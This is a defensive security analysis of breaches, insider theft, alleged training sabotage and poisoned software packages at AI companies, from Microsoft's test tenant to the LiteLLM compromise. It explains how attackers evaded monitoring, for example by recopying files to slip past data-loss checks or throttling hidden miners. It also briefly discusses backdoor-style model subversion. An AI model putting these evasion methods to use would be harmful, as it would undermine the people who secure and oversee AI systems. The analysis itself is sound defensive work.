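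Microsoft (2023) replied that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It said the exposed information belonged to two former employees and their workstations, and blamed the way the researcher had made and shared the link rather than a flaw in Azure's storage. It also disclosed that its own scanner had found the link in the GitHub repository, but that the finding had been wrongly labelled a false positive. Microsoft has since corrected the cause and widened a second scanner, which now looks for any signed link that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

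Only Wiz is proven to have had access. In its reply, Microsoft addressed the risk to customers but did not say whether anyone else had used the link or whether it had compared the model files with clean copies. It may not have been able to tell whether others used the link. By default, Azure keeps summary records of storage activity for 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link was exposed, so finding out would depend on whether the research team had turned on fuller logging.

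### The test account that led to executives' email

On 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading company email. The American and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In late November 2023, the group had guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings.

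Six days later, Microsoft (2024) explained in a technical report how the intruders got from the test account to corporate email. The account had no second login factor. From there the intruders reached an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Cloud applications can have permissions separate from those of their users, and this one had more than a test should need. The intruders used it to give applications under their control access to employees' mailboxes.

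On paper, the test environment was separate from the corporate one, as control 8.31 requires, but a single leftover permission connected them. The permission belonged to a program, so a reviewer who checked which people could log in to corporate systems might well have missed it.

RAND asks for a second login factor even at SL1. One of the world's most capable intelligence services broke into a Microsoft test tenant that lacked one. It might have found another way in, and RAND would not expect SL1 or even SL3 to keep it out. But Microsoft acknowledged that its current rules would have required the second factor if the same team had set up the tenant in 2024. The company had improved its standard without applying it to existing systems.

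Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and removed the group's access to email on or about the next day. The company's filings with the American financial regulator date the start of the intrusion only to "late November", so the group went undetected for six or seven weeks. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), which reproduces the filings, puts the start at 27 November, 46 days before detection, but the filings don't support such a precise date.

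Microsoft's security team discovered the breach by reviewing records of programs' access to mailboxes and applying what it already knew about Midnight Blizzard's habits. The group had made few password attempts against a small number of accounts to avoid triggering lockouts. It also sent its traffic through ordinary customers' home internet connections, so a list of suspicious addresses would have been little help. The mailbox records were more useful because the intruders had to open mailboxes to get what they wanted, but they revealed the compromise only after it had spread beyond the test environment.

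The proven losses grew over time. In January, Microsoft reported that the group had taken emails and attachments from a "very small percentage" of accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. The intruders had first looked for information about themselves. At that point, Microsoft had no evidence that they had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

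On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen email to enter some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was warning those customers. The group had also done up to ten times as much password guessing in February as in January. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised systems serving customers.

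The two statements don't necessarily conflict. The March update describes activity in "recent weeks", so the group may have reached the source code only after the January announcement. Closing the mailboxes did not invalidate the secrets inside them, so Microsoft had to find each one and have its owner replace it. The March update does not mention AI systems, and nobody has publicly shown that the group reached any model, dataset or evaluation set. The case is relevant because an attacker could take the same route at an AI developer, from a neglected test account to whatever that account's applications can open.

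### What an open Ray cluster gives away

Large models don't fit in the memory of a single machine. Ray, free software maintained by the company Anyscale, spreads the work across a group of machines called a cluster, and a researcher can submit a job to all of them from one place. Until late 2025, Ray had no login for submitting jobs, so anyone who could reach the right part of a cluster over the network could run any program on it.

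Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running systems, reported in March 2024 that training clusters usually have access to datasets and models, either on their own disks or in cloud storage, and to passwords and keys for other services. On clusters that attackers had already entered, Oligo found database passwords and keys to the victims' accounts with OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It also found Hugging Face keys that would have let the holder replace a company's models there. Many of the clusters ran with the highest level of privilege, which gave intruders the same privilege.

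The machines are valuable too. Renting one of the most expensive types from Amazon for a year cost $858,480 at the time. The attackers used many of the machines to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense.

Oligo followed up with Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, which covers a second campaign by different attackers.

| | Campaign reported in March 2024 | Campaign reported in November 2025 |
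|---|---|---|
| Ray servers open to the internet | Thousands | Between 200,000 and 230,000, some of them decoys |
| Confirmed as compromised | "Hundreds" of clusters, or "thousands" of servers | A portion, with no total |
| Earliest sign of activity | 5 September 2023 | Possibly September 2024 |
| Proven | Cryptocurrency mining, remote control of machines, theft of scrambled passwords | Mining, remote control, theft of database passwords, use of machines to attack other websites |
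| Possible | Copying models and data, or altering models during training | Copying models, source code and user data |

The two figures for 2024 may both be right, because a cluster contains many machines. Oligo is less consistent about how many companies were exposed, saying "thousands" in one place and "hundreds" in another. It also estimates that the affected machines were worth almost a billion dollars. At the highest rental price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate covers machines that "might have been" compromised, and doesn't measure what their owners lost.

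The starting date is better supported because Ray keeps a history of submitted jobs. On one cluster, the oldest command giving an intruder remote control dated from 5 September 2023. Oligo calls this at least seven months of access, although the interval to the end of March 2024 is slightly shorter. Intruders probably had access to most of the other compromised clusters for much less time. Oligo dates the first mining program it noticed to 21 February 2024.

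The 200,000 or more open servers counted in 2025 include some honeypots, decoys that security researchers put online to attract attackers, so the count is not the number of victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz document some large compromises, including a cluster of more than a thousand machines that would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers generally limited their use of a machine's processors to about 60 percent and named their programs after ordinary system processes. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics chips as idle while a hidden mining program was using them.

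The attackers were also hard to stop. They distributed their programs through GitLab, a code-sharing site, which removed their account on 5 November 2025. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them a week later, but they opened a new account within two hours.

The most serious finding for AI development is that one server had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the archive as everything the company had done for several years. They say it would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because that would require compression of at least 4,000 to one. They show that the attackers could reach the archive but report no evidence that anyone copied it. Similarly, they write that attackers "could steal" the proprietary models found on other machines.

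The miners apparently wanted computing power and may have had no interest in the clusters' models. Their access would have been just as useful to a spy or a saboteur, including one who wanted to poison the training data. Neither report confirms that anyone stole model weights or altered a model, so the proven harm is mostly stolen computing time and passwords.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Oligo, a company with a product to sell. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected, but takes its dates from Oligo. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* also attributes its account to Oligo. The job histories and running mining programs are still direct evidence that the attacks happened, but the totals and dollar values are less well supported.

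### A flaw or a documented design

In 2023, three groups of security researchers reported problems in Ray. The report from one group, Bishop Fox (2023), included the missing login. The three groups' reports led to five CVEs, which are entries in the public register of software flaws. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, which concerned the login.

Anyscale argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray's missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyone who can reach the cluster is supposed to have that power, so protection has to come from the network, which controls access to the cluster. Anyscale also worried that a login would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect network security. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future version as an extra layer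 of protection.

Leaving out a login is defensible. Ray's *Security* documentation page warns users that anyone with access to the relevant services can run arbitrary code. On a properly isolated network, outsiders can't reach those services, so the missing login doesn't help them.

Oligo replied that many people don't deploy Ray on such a network, and that the available examples encouraged this. Templates for setting up Ray, including one in the official guide for a common cloud platform, made the dashboard listen on all of the machine's network interfaces. Industry experts who discussed the problem with Oligo had not known about the job-submission service. Many automated scanners also skip disputed entries, so a security team could run its usual checks and get no warning. Google's database of open-source flaws did not contain the entry when Oligo looked in 2024, but it now includes it as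 OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), still marked as disputed.

*CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how an outsider could run code on Ray. Without settling the dispute, it also gives the vendor's view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray belongs on a strictly controlled network.

Ray's design was a mistake for software distributed to researchers. Its safety depended on each user reading a warning and configuring a network correctly, and most Ray users are specialists in machine learning. Even if a large share of the 200,000 open servers were decoys, too many users had failed to do this for the fault to be theirs alone. Anyscale is right that Ray worked as documented, and a login would not have protected a badly isolated cluster against every attack. But the company's later changes suggest that it came to accept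 at least part of the case against the design.

### What has changed in Ray

Saglam (2025) announced the promised login in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on 21 November 2025, almost two years after Anyscale's original statement and three days after Oligo's second report. From version 2.52, a Ray cluster can require every machine and user to present a token, which is a secret string, and reject requests without it.

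The protection was initially off by default in version 2.52, although Saglam called it an "opt-out" feature. The security company VulnCheck registered this default as a new flaw on 26 November. By 2 December the register had withdrawn the entry. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the entry did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the disputed entry from 2023. The withdrawal upheld Anyscale's position, but the company was already planning to change the default.

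Ray 2.59 turned on the token by default for clusters on a researcher's own machine. However, one common way of starting a cluster still runs it without a login if no token exists, and only prints a warning. Version 2.61 is meant to close this gap and extend the default to every cluster, including those spread over many machines. According to its documentation, starting a cluster that way without a token will fail, and anyone who wants an open cluster will have to disable the protection explicitly.

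The token provides limited protection. Everyone on a cluster shares the same one, it never expires, and it crosses the network in plain text unless the owner adds encryption. Ray's developers still tell users to isolate the network and treat the token as an additional measure. Ray has no access controls among the developers who use a cluster, so a company that wants least privilege has to give different projects separate clusters. Clusters on older versions remain as exposed as before until someone upgrades or isolates them.

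### Listing permissions as well as machines

A conventional inventory of files, servers and accounts would have helped find forgotten Ray clusters and perhaps Microsoft's old test tenant. It would have missed the signed link, and it might have listed the test application without showing that the application could open corporate systems. An inventory for a research environment therefore has to cover permissions too, although some permissions leave no record to list.

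The practical choice is to avoid signed links that cannot be traced. Azure also offers links tied to an identifiable user, which last at most seven days, and links that follow a policy on the server, so an administrator can cancel them centrally. Microsoft generally recommends that signed links last an hour or less, but a public download page has to work for months. Wiz suggests keeping public datasets in their own storage account, which suits research better because an over-permissive link would then expose nothing private. Trend Micro, which investigated another case of over-permissive signed links with Microsoft, relays Microsoft's request that researchers report a suspicious link without using it to look inside.

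For test accounts, Microsoft advises customers to review the privileges of every identity, including applications, and to look most closely at any that are unfamiliar or no longer used. This takes time in a research organisation, where people start many short projects and may leave without cleaning them up. An expiry date on each test environment would reduce the work, but somebody has to question renewals, as the extension of Microsoft's download link to 2051 shows.

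Open clusters are the easiest of these to find, because a check from outside the company's network will show whether strangers can connect. Anyscale provides a free tool that runs this check on Ray clusters. The tool can't show what the cluster was able to reach while it was open, so the security team has to ask the researchers which models, datasets and keys they had connected to it, then replace every key.

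## Insiders: theft at Google and sabotage at ByteDance

A check from outside can find an open cluster, but not an employee who misuses access the company gave them. Security specialists call this danger the insider threat. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying confidential designs for AI supercomputers, and a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with the training of its models. The Google case was tried in public, whereas most of what is known about the ByteDance case comes from the company and the press.

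### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its data centres use GPUs efficiently. GPUs are chips suited to AI calculations. Google buys them from another company and also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding's job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded such information to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

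They sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concerned TPUs, two concerned Google's GPU systems, and two concerned a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The documents described the chips in detail, along with the software that makes thousands of them work together. None of the categories covered model weights, training data or evaluation sets. A competitor with these documents would have learned a lot about building a machine to train large models, but would still have had to train its own model.

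The size of the theft depends on what is counted. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the first version of the charges, put it at more than 500 files, and the 2025 version raised this to more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that by the hearings after the trial, the government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that only 105 documents were at issue in the trial itself.

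### Why Google found out late

Prosecutors said Google monitored certain transfers out of its network and kept logs of the files that employees sent to cloud storage. It also compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where their account was logged in, and alerted the security team if the two didn't match.

Ding copied the contents of the files into new documents on his work laptop and uploaded those instead of the originals. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. They didn't say which check it defeated, but the monitoring was most likely better at recognising a known confidential file than the same text in a new one. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Google's staff "weren't labeling things correctly" and that nobody seemed to understand the system. If he was right, software that relied on the labels would also have missed documents.

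The amount of data was also small. If each of the 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, the total was 1.4 gigabytes, or about 4 megabytes for each day of the copying period. RAND suggests capping the data that leaves a protected system each year at 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that cap would let 1.4 gigabytes out in about ten days, so an egress limit designed for weights does almost nothing to prevent the theft of documents.

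On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected it. Six days later he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or the two Chinese companies he was involved with. One had offered to make him chief technology officer, and he had founded the other, Zhisuan.

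On or about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as the company's chief executive. Google cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. By then, 587 days had passed since the first upload and 241 since the last in that series.

The logs had therefore recorded the copying, but Google had no reason to look at them until 2 December. The prosecutors' account mentions no search of Ding's earlier activity until the news from Beijing arrived, which suggests that the investigators treated the December upload as a single incident. According to the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he did this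 after signing the statement. Google could not have seen a transfer from his private account to his private computer, but a search on 8 December might have revealed the earlier uploads before he made that transfer.

### What the court decided

The jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

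Judge Vince Chhabria let Ding's theft convictions stand. In June he wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

The acquittal depended on the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from the last months of 2023. They argued that the December download was part of the same continuing crime, but Chhabria replied at a hearing that they had not made that argument to the jury. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that even the later evidence merely suggested an intent "to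 make money off the Chinese government".

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought it too low for the seriousness of Ding's conduct. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

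| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Ding stole trade secrets in all seven categories | The jury convicted him and the judge agreed; he is appealing |
| He meant to benefit himself and his company | The judge called the evidence overwhelming |
| He meant to benefit the Chinese government | The jury convicted him, but the judge found the evidence insufficient |
| He used the documents or passed them on | His lawyers denied it, and the theft charges didn't depend on it |
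| His method of copying helped him avoid detection | Prosecutors alleged it; the jury did not have to decide it |

The guilty verdicts also don't mean that everything Ding copied was a trade secret. His lawyers said that the jury had found no proof for 97 of 112 alleged secrets, which would leave 15, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). The number comes from a defence motion, but it is consistent with a conviction on every count if the jury found at least one secret in each category.

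The value of the documents is also disputed. The government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyer compared them to one piece of a puzzle and argued that the value came from the billions Google had spent on building the machines. Both arguments have some force. A design document helps its reader avoid mistakes that others have already made, but a start-up without chips or money can't do much with it.

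In October 2026, the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm, for allegedly giving Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding signed 7 percent of Zhisuan over to a company affiliated with MiraclePlus in return for capital.

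### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern in August. It accused him of maliciously interfering with model training in a research project run by its commercial technology team. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

The rumours had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused over $10 million in losses. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated but did not offer its own. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, 8,000 GPUs cost $384,000 a day, so a $10 million loss would mean the entire cluster produced nothing useful for 26 days. Interference with one research project could hardly have caused that unless the project was using the whole cluster.

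A month later ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), Reuters reported, citing the state-owned *Legal Weekly*. The company accused him of tampering with code to disrupt his team's training jobs. According to an internal notice quoted in the Chinese press, he interfered with the jobs in June and July 2024 because he was angry about how the team allocated computing resources. If those dates are right, he was dismissed no more than three months after the interference began.

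The sum claimed in the lawsuit is about a ninth of the rumoured loss, which is some evidence that the rumoured figure was too high. However, a company may claim less than it lost if it can't prove the rest or doesn't expect an intern to be able to pay.

Chinese press accounts also reported that the intern denied the accusations, saying that he had already left and that someone else had altered the code. He did not reply to Reuters. ByteDance's public statement gave no technical details of what he had changed or how the team had traced it to him, so outsiders can't tell which version is true. Prosecutors had to prove the accusations against Ding to a jury, whereas the only support for these accusations is ByteDance's own account. Even a judgment for ByteDance would be a civil finding about damages rather than a criminal conviction.

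### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

Sabotage of a training run can go unnoticed because training runs also go wrong by accident. Code contains mistakes, chips fail, and a setting that worked for a small model may not work for a large one. If the result is disappointing, researchers will first suspect their own idea or code, usually correctly.

Honest runs also differ. A program normally gives the weights random starting values and shuffles the training data, so two runs of the same code produce different models. Even when both choices are fixed, the results can differ, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, at a common level of precision, a computer that adds 1 to 100 million gets 100 million, because it can't store the difference. If it then subtracts 100 million, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets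 1. Thousands of processors working in parallel may add up their results in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over millions of steps.

This variation can hide deliberate damage. Suppose that a team's honest runs vary in their test scores with a standard deviation of half a point, and that a saboteur's change costs half a point on average. The team wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The usual formula for the number of runs needed on each side is

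n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ damage)²

In this case, that means about 16 runs with the suspect code and 16 without it, which is feasible for a small experiment but not for a model that takes months to train. If the change causes a two-point drop instead, one run of each is enough.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or wastes computing power, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, for instance through a backdoor. They are less worried about sabotage because they consider it relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance and testing the model's abilities.

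This is probably true of a finished product whose makers know roughly how well it should perform. It is less convincing for research, where runs often test new ideas and nobody knows what score an untried method should get. Sabotage can therefore make a good method look bad. The team may then abandon it, and that loss won't appear in any count of wasted GPU hours. A benchmark can also show that something is wrong without showing that a person caused it.

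Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that hostile states would put much effort into sabotage while AI matters as little to weapons as it does now. The accusation at ByteDance involves a much more ordinary motive, an employee's resentment of his colleagues. Sabotage takes such an employee little effort because he already has access.

### Theft and sabotage compared

Theft like Ding's doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so the only signs are the transfer itself and whatever the thief later does with the material. Victims of sabotage notice its effects, perhaps within hours, but may spend weeks looking for a bug before they consider that someone caused the problem on purpose.

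The harm from theft and sabotage also develops differently. Google still had its designs after the theft, and its loss depended on whether a competitor could use them. A sabotaged team loses computing time immediately. Once it discovers the interference, it also loses confidence in its other results and has to decide which earlier experiments to repeat. A team with clean code and old checkpoints may be able to recover from sabotage, but a company can't remove a stolen design from a competitor's memory.

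Limits on write access do little against theft but are more useful against sabotage, because a saboteur has to change code, data or settings, or disrupt the machines that run other people's jobs.

### Dividing up sensitive work

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. One person should write a change to the training code, another should approve it, and neither should control the logs that record it. Two-person approval, which RAND calls for at SL3 and above, is one form of this, but it can't stop a saboteur who affects a run without changing reviewed code.

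The rule's main weakness in a research team is that it doesn't cover all the code people run. Companies usually review changes to shared code, but researchers also use private scripts, temporary settings and unfinished experiments that nobody else reads. If these run on the same machines and with the same permissions as everyone else's jobs, one person can damage another's work without submitting a change for review. Giving each project its own permissions removes much of this risk without requiring anyone to read more code.

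Review takes time from the people who have the least to spare. If 20 researchers each make three changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the team spends 20 hours a day on reviewing, the work of two and a half people. A sensible team would review everything that affects shared systems or an expensive run, but not small private experiments. Review also finds honest mistakes, which are far more common than sabotage, so only part of the time should be counted as security work.

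The equivalent measure against theft is least privilege. Ding worked on software for GPUs, but five of the seven categories concerned TPUs or the network card. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The defence countered that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents. The two claims may describe different documents, but if the defence was even partly right, narrower access would have reduced what Ding could take. It would also have made honest engineers' work harder, because those who integrate chips, networks and software need to understand one another's designs.

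### Logs that nobody can quietly change

A log is weak evidence against an insider who can edit it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters or deletes an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the company regularly sends the latest hash to a separate system run by other people. If someone then rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match the copy.

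In a dispute like the one at ByteDance, such a log could show which account changed which file and when, and whether that account was still in use after its owner left. It could not prove who was at the keyboard. Shared accounts would make it nearly useless, because anyone on the team could have made any entry. The log also can't reveal that an entry was false when first written.

Ding's case shows a more basic limit. Nothing suggests that he altered Google's records, but they were no help until somebody searched them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend insider-threat programmes alongside secure logs. The most useful rule for such a programme may be that when the company catches an employee moving confidential files, it searches that employee's whole history before accepting an explanation. This takes little work because it applies to few people. Constantly analysing everyone's behaviour takes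 much more storage and analysts' time, and it also loses some of the staff's trust.

### Repeating a run to check it

A training run is repeatable if someone else can start from the same code, data, settings and random choices and get exactly the same weights. Repeating such a run is a strong test for interference, because a different result means something in the original run did not match the record, whether through tampering or a faulty chip.

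A team can check random stretches of training instead of repeating the whole run, which would double the computation. For each stretch, it reloads the checkpoint from the start and runs training forward to the next checkpoint. If interference affected a fraction f of the stretches, the chance of catching it with k checks is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. With a tenth of the stretches affected, 20 checks have an 88 percent chance of catching it. For a run of 1,000 stretches, those checks add 2 percent to the computation. They are unlikely to catch a single brief change, which would affect only one of the 1,000 stretches.

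A repeat only shows that the run followed its recorded instructions. If the saboteur changed the code before the run began, the repeat will reproduce the damage. The team therefore has to repeat the run from code that someone has reviewed, preferably on machines that the original researchers don't control.

Exact repeatability also slows research. The processors have to add their results in a fixed order, which is often slower, and the team can't freely update its software or change the number of chips partway through a run. Many researchers would reasonably refuse this for everyday experiments. A less demanding compromise is to keep one small reference run with a known exact result and repeat it every night. If the result changes when nobody has approved a change to the shared code or machines, someone should find out why before the team blames its latest idea for poor results.

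## Compromised software packages: PyTorch, LiteLLM and Mercor

The ByteDance intern allegedly changed code his own team used. But much of the code in an AI development environment comes from strangers, and researchers install it themselves. An attacker who tampers with that code before researchers download it can get into the environment without an account.

Most of this software arrives as packages, which a programmer can add with a single command. Anyone can publish packages for Python, the main language of AI research, on a public site called the Python Package Index (PyPI). Packages usually depend on other packages, which depend on others in turn, and the installer fetches them all. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a 2024 Google paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, describes a flawed component that sat as many as twelve layers down in some programs, so few of the people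 who ran them are likely to have known it was there.

Build systems also run tools from other projects. A build system is a set of servers that automatically tests a project's code, packages it into a release and publishes it. It needs credentials to publish, and a compromised tool may be able to read them.

Model files are a less obvious route of attack, because weights are only numbers. But Python's traditional format for saved objects also contains instructions for rebuilding them, and the loading program follows those instructions whatever they are. Someone who shares a model in such a format can include a program that runs on the downloader's machine. The models in Microsoft's exposed storage account were in such a format. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that in 2023 and early 2024 several freely shared models turned out to contain hidden programs of this kind, some of which could copy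 data out or let an attacker back into the machine later.

### PyTorch's nightly build, December 2022

PyTorch, the training framework, has a stable version and a nightly version built from the latest code for people who want new features early. In December 2022, the nightly version for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own site. Somebody published a different package with the same name on PyPI, and the standard installer gave the PyPI package priority. Anyone who used that installer to install the Linux nightly version from 25 to 30 December received the PyPI package instead of PyTorch's.

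PyTorch explained on 31 December that the fake package collected the user's name, the machine's settings, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. It skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes, so it could take at most about 100 megabytes from the home folder, far too little for the weights of a large model. But a login key is only a few kilobytes and may give access to the storage that holds the weights.

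The compromise did not affect the stable version, and the harmful program ran only when other code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The PyTorch team learned of the problem at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December, but did not say who had reported it. The uploader later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). Victims could not verify this, so it was sensible to replace their keys anyway.

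PyTorch had used the name torchtriton on its own package index without reserving it on PyPI, the public index. It has since renamed the package and registered a placeholder on PyPI, which prevents the same attack but not other kinds of attack.

### How attackers came to publish LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published two doctored versions of it. They had the project's publishing credentials, so they didn't need to create a lookalike package.

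They probably got these from an earlier victim. The security company Akamai (2026) reports that the attackers appear to have used credentials stolen in earlier attacks in later ones. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to 19 March, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. They went on to npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages, and to KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx. They reached LiteLLM on 24 March and the package Telnyx on 27 March.

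LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, acknowledge in *Security Townhall Updates* that the build did not pin Trivy to a known version. They also acknowledge that every build step shared one environment, in which the publishing credentials were permanently available. The scanner did not need those credentials, so applying least privilege would have denied it access to them. PyPI has required publishers to log in with a second factor since 2024, but this offers little protection against a stolen token, because a token lets an automated system publish without a person logging in.

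The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. The project's public source code stayed clean, so even someone who read it carefully would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide on Mozilla.ai's blog, uses the case to warn about packages that do not match their source code.

### Two and a half hours on PyPI

The doctored versions searched a machine for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes and reports more than 119,000 downloads.

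PyPI's figure of 152 minutes fits the number of downloads much better than 40 minutes does. Over 40 minutes, people and programs would have downloaded the doctored versions almost 3,000 times a minute, although the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM is about 1,700. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780, a little under half of normal. From this ratio, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installations took the newest version and the rest had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they asked for a particular version. The estimate assumes that traffic that morning was typical. The number of victims is much less certain than the number of downloads, because a build system may download the same package many times a day.

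A bug in the attackers' malware helped reveal the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, an AI research company. Nobody there had deliberately installed that copy of LiteLLM, which had come with a code editor plug-in. FutureSearch made the first report to PyPI, an hour and 19 minutes after the upload by PyPI's count. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

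PyPI took another hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package. Meanwhile, someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed a public warning on GitHub, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. The Telnyx package stayed up longer, for 3 hours and 42 minutes, although PyPI's system quarantined it automatically once trusted reporters had flagged it.

### How a short exposure becomes long access

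Removing a malicious package from PyPI stops new downloads but doesn't invalidate the secrets it has already stolen. A thief who copies a permanent cloud key can use it until its owner replaces it, whereas a token that expires after 15 minutes soon becomes useless. PyPI therefore recommends Trusted Publishers, an arrangement in which the build system receives a short-lived token for each release instead of storing a permanent one.

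Uninstalling LiteLLM wasn't enough because, according to FutureSearch, the malware also tried to install a second program that would remain. On some clusters it also tried to read every secret and spread to every machine. On the day of the attack, FutureSearch advised anyone affected to assume that the attackers had all credentials on the machine. For an AI developer, this could mean replacing the keys to datasets, checkpoints and outside suppliers' accounts, and training jobs that depend on the old keys may stop in the meantime.

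A list of approved destinations for outbound traffic might have blocked the upload of the stolen secrets. It would have to specify exact addresses, because the attackers used one that a hurried reviewer could mistake for LiteLLM's. It would also have to cover more than websites, because the fake package in the PyTorch attack sent its data out through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses.

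### The breach at Mercor

Mercor pays specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is valued at $10 billion and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In early April, Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected specialists on 25 June, gives the most precise account. An intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. A package that was online for two and a half hours led to about six days of access. Mercor doesn't describe in detail how the intruder got in, but the malware was designed to steal credentials, so stolen credentials are the most likely explanation.

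In the notice, Mercor claims to have "quickly detected and blocked the activity" but does not give the date of detection, so the dwell time could be anything up to six days. Mercor also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which better describes Trivy.

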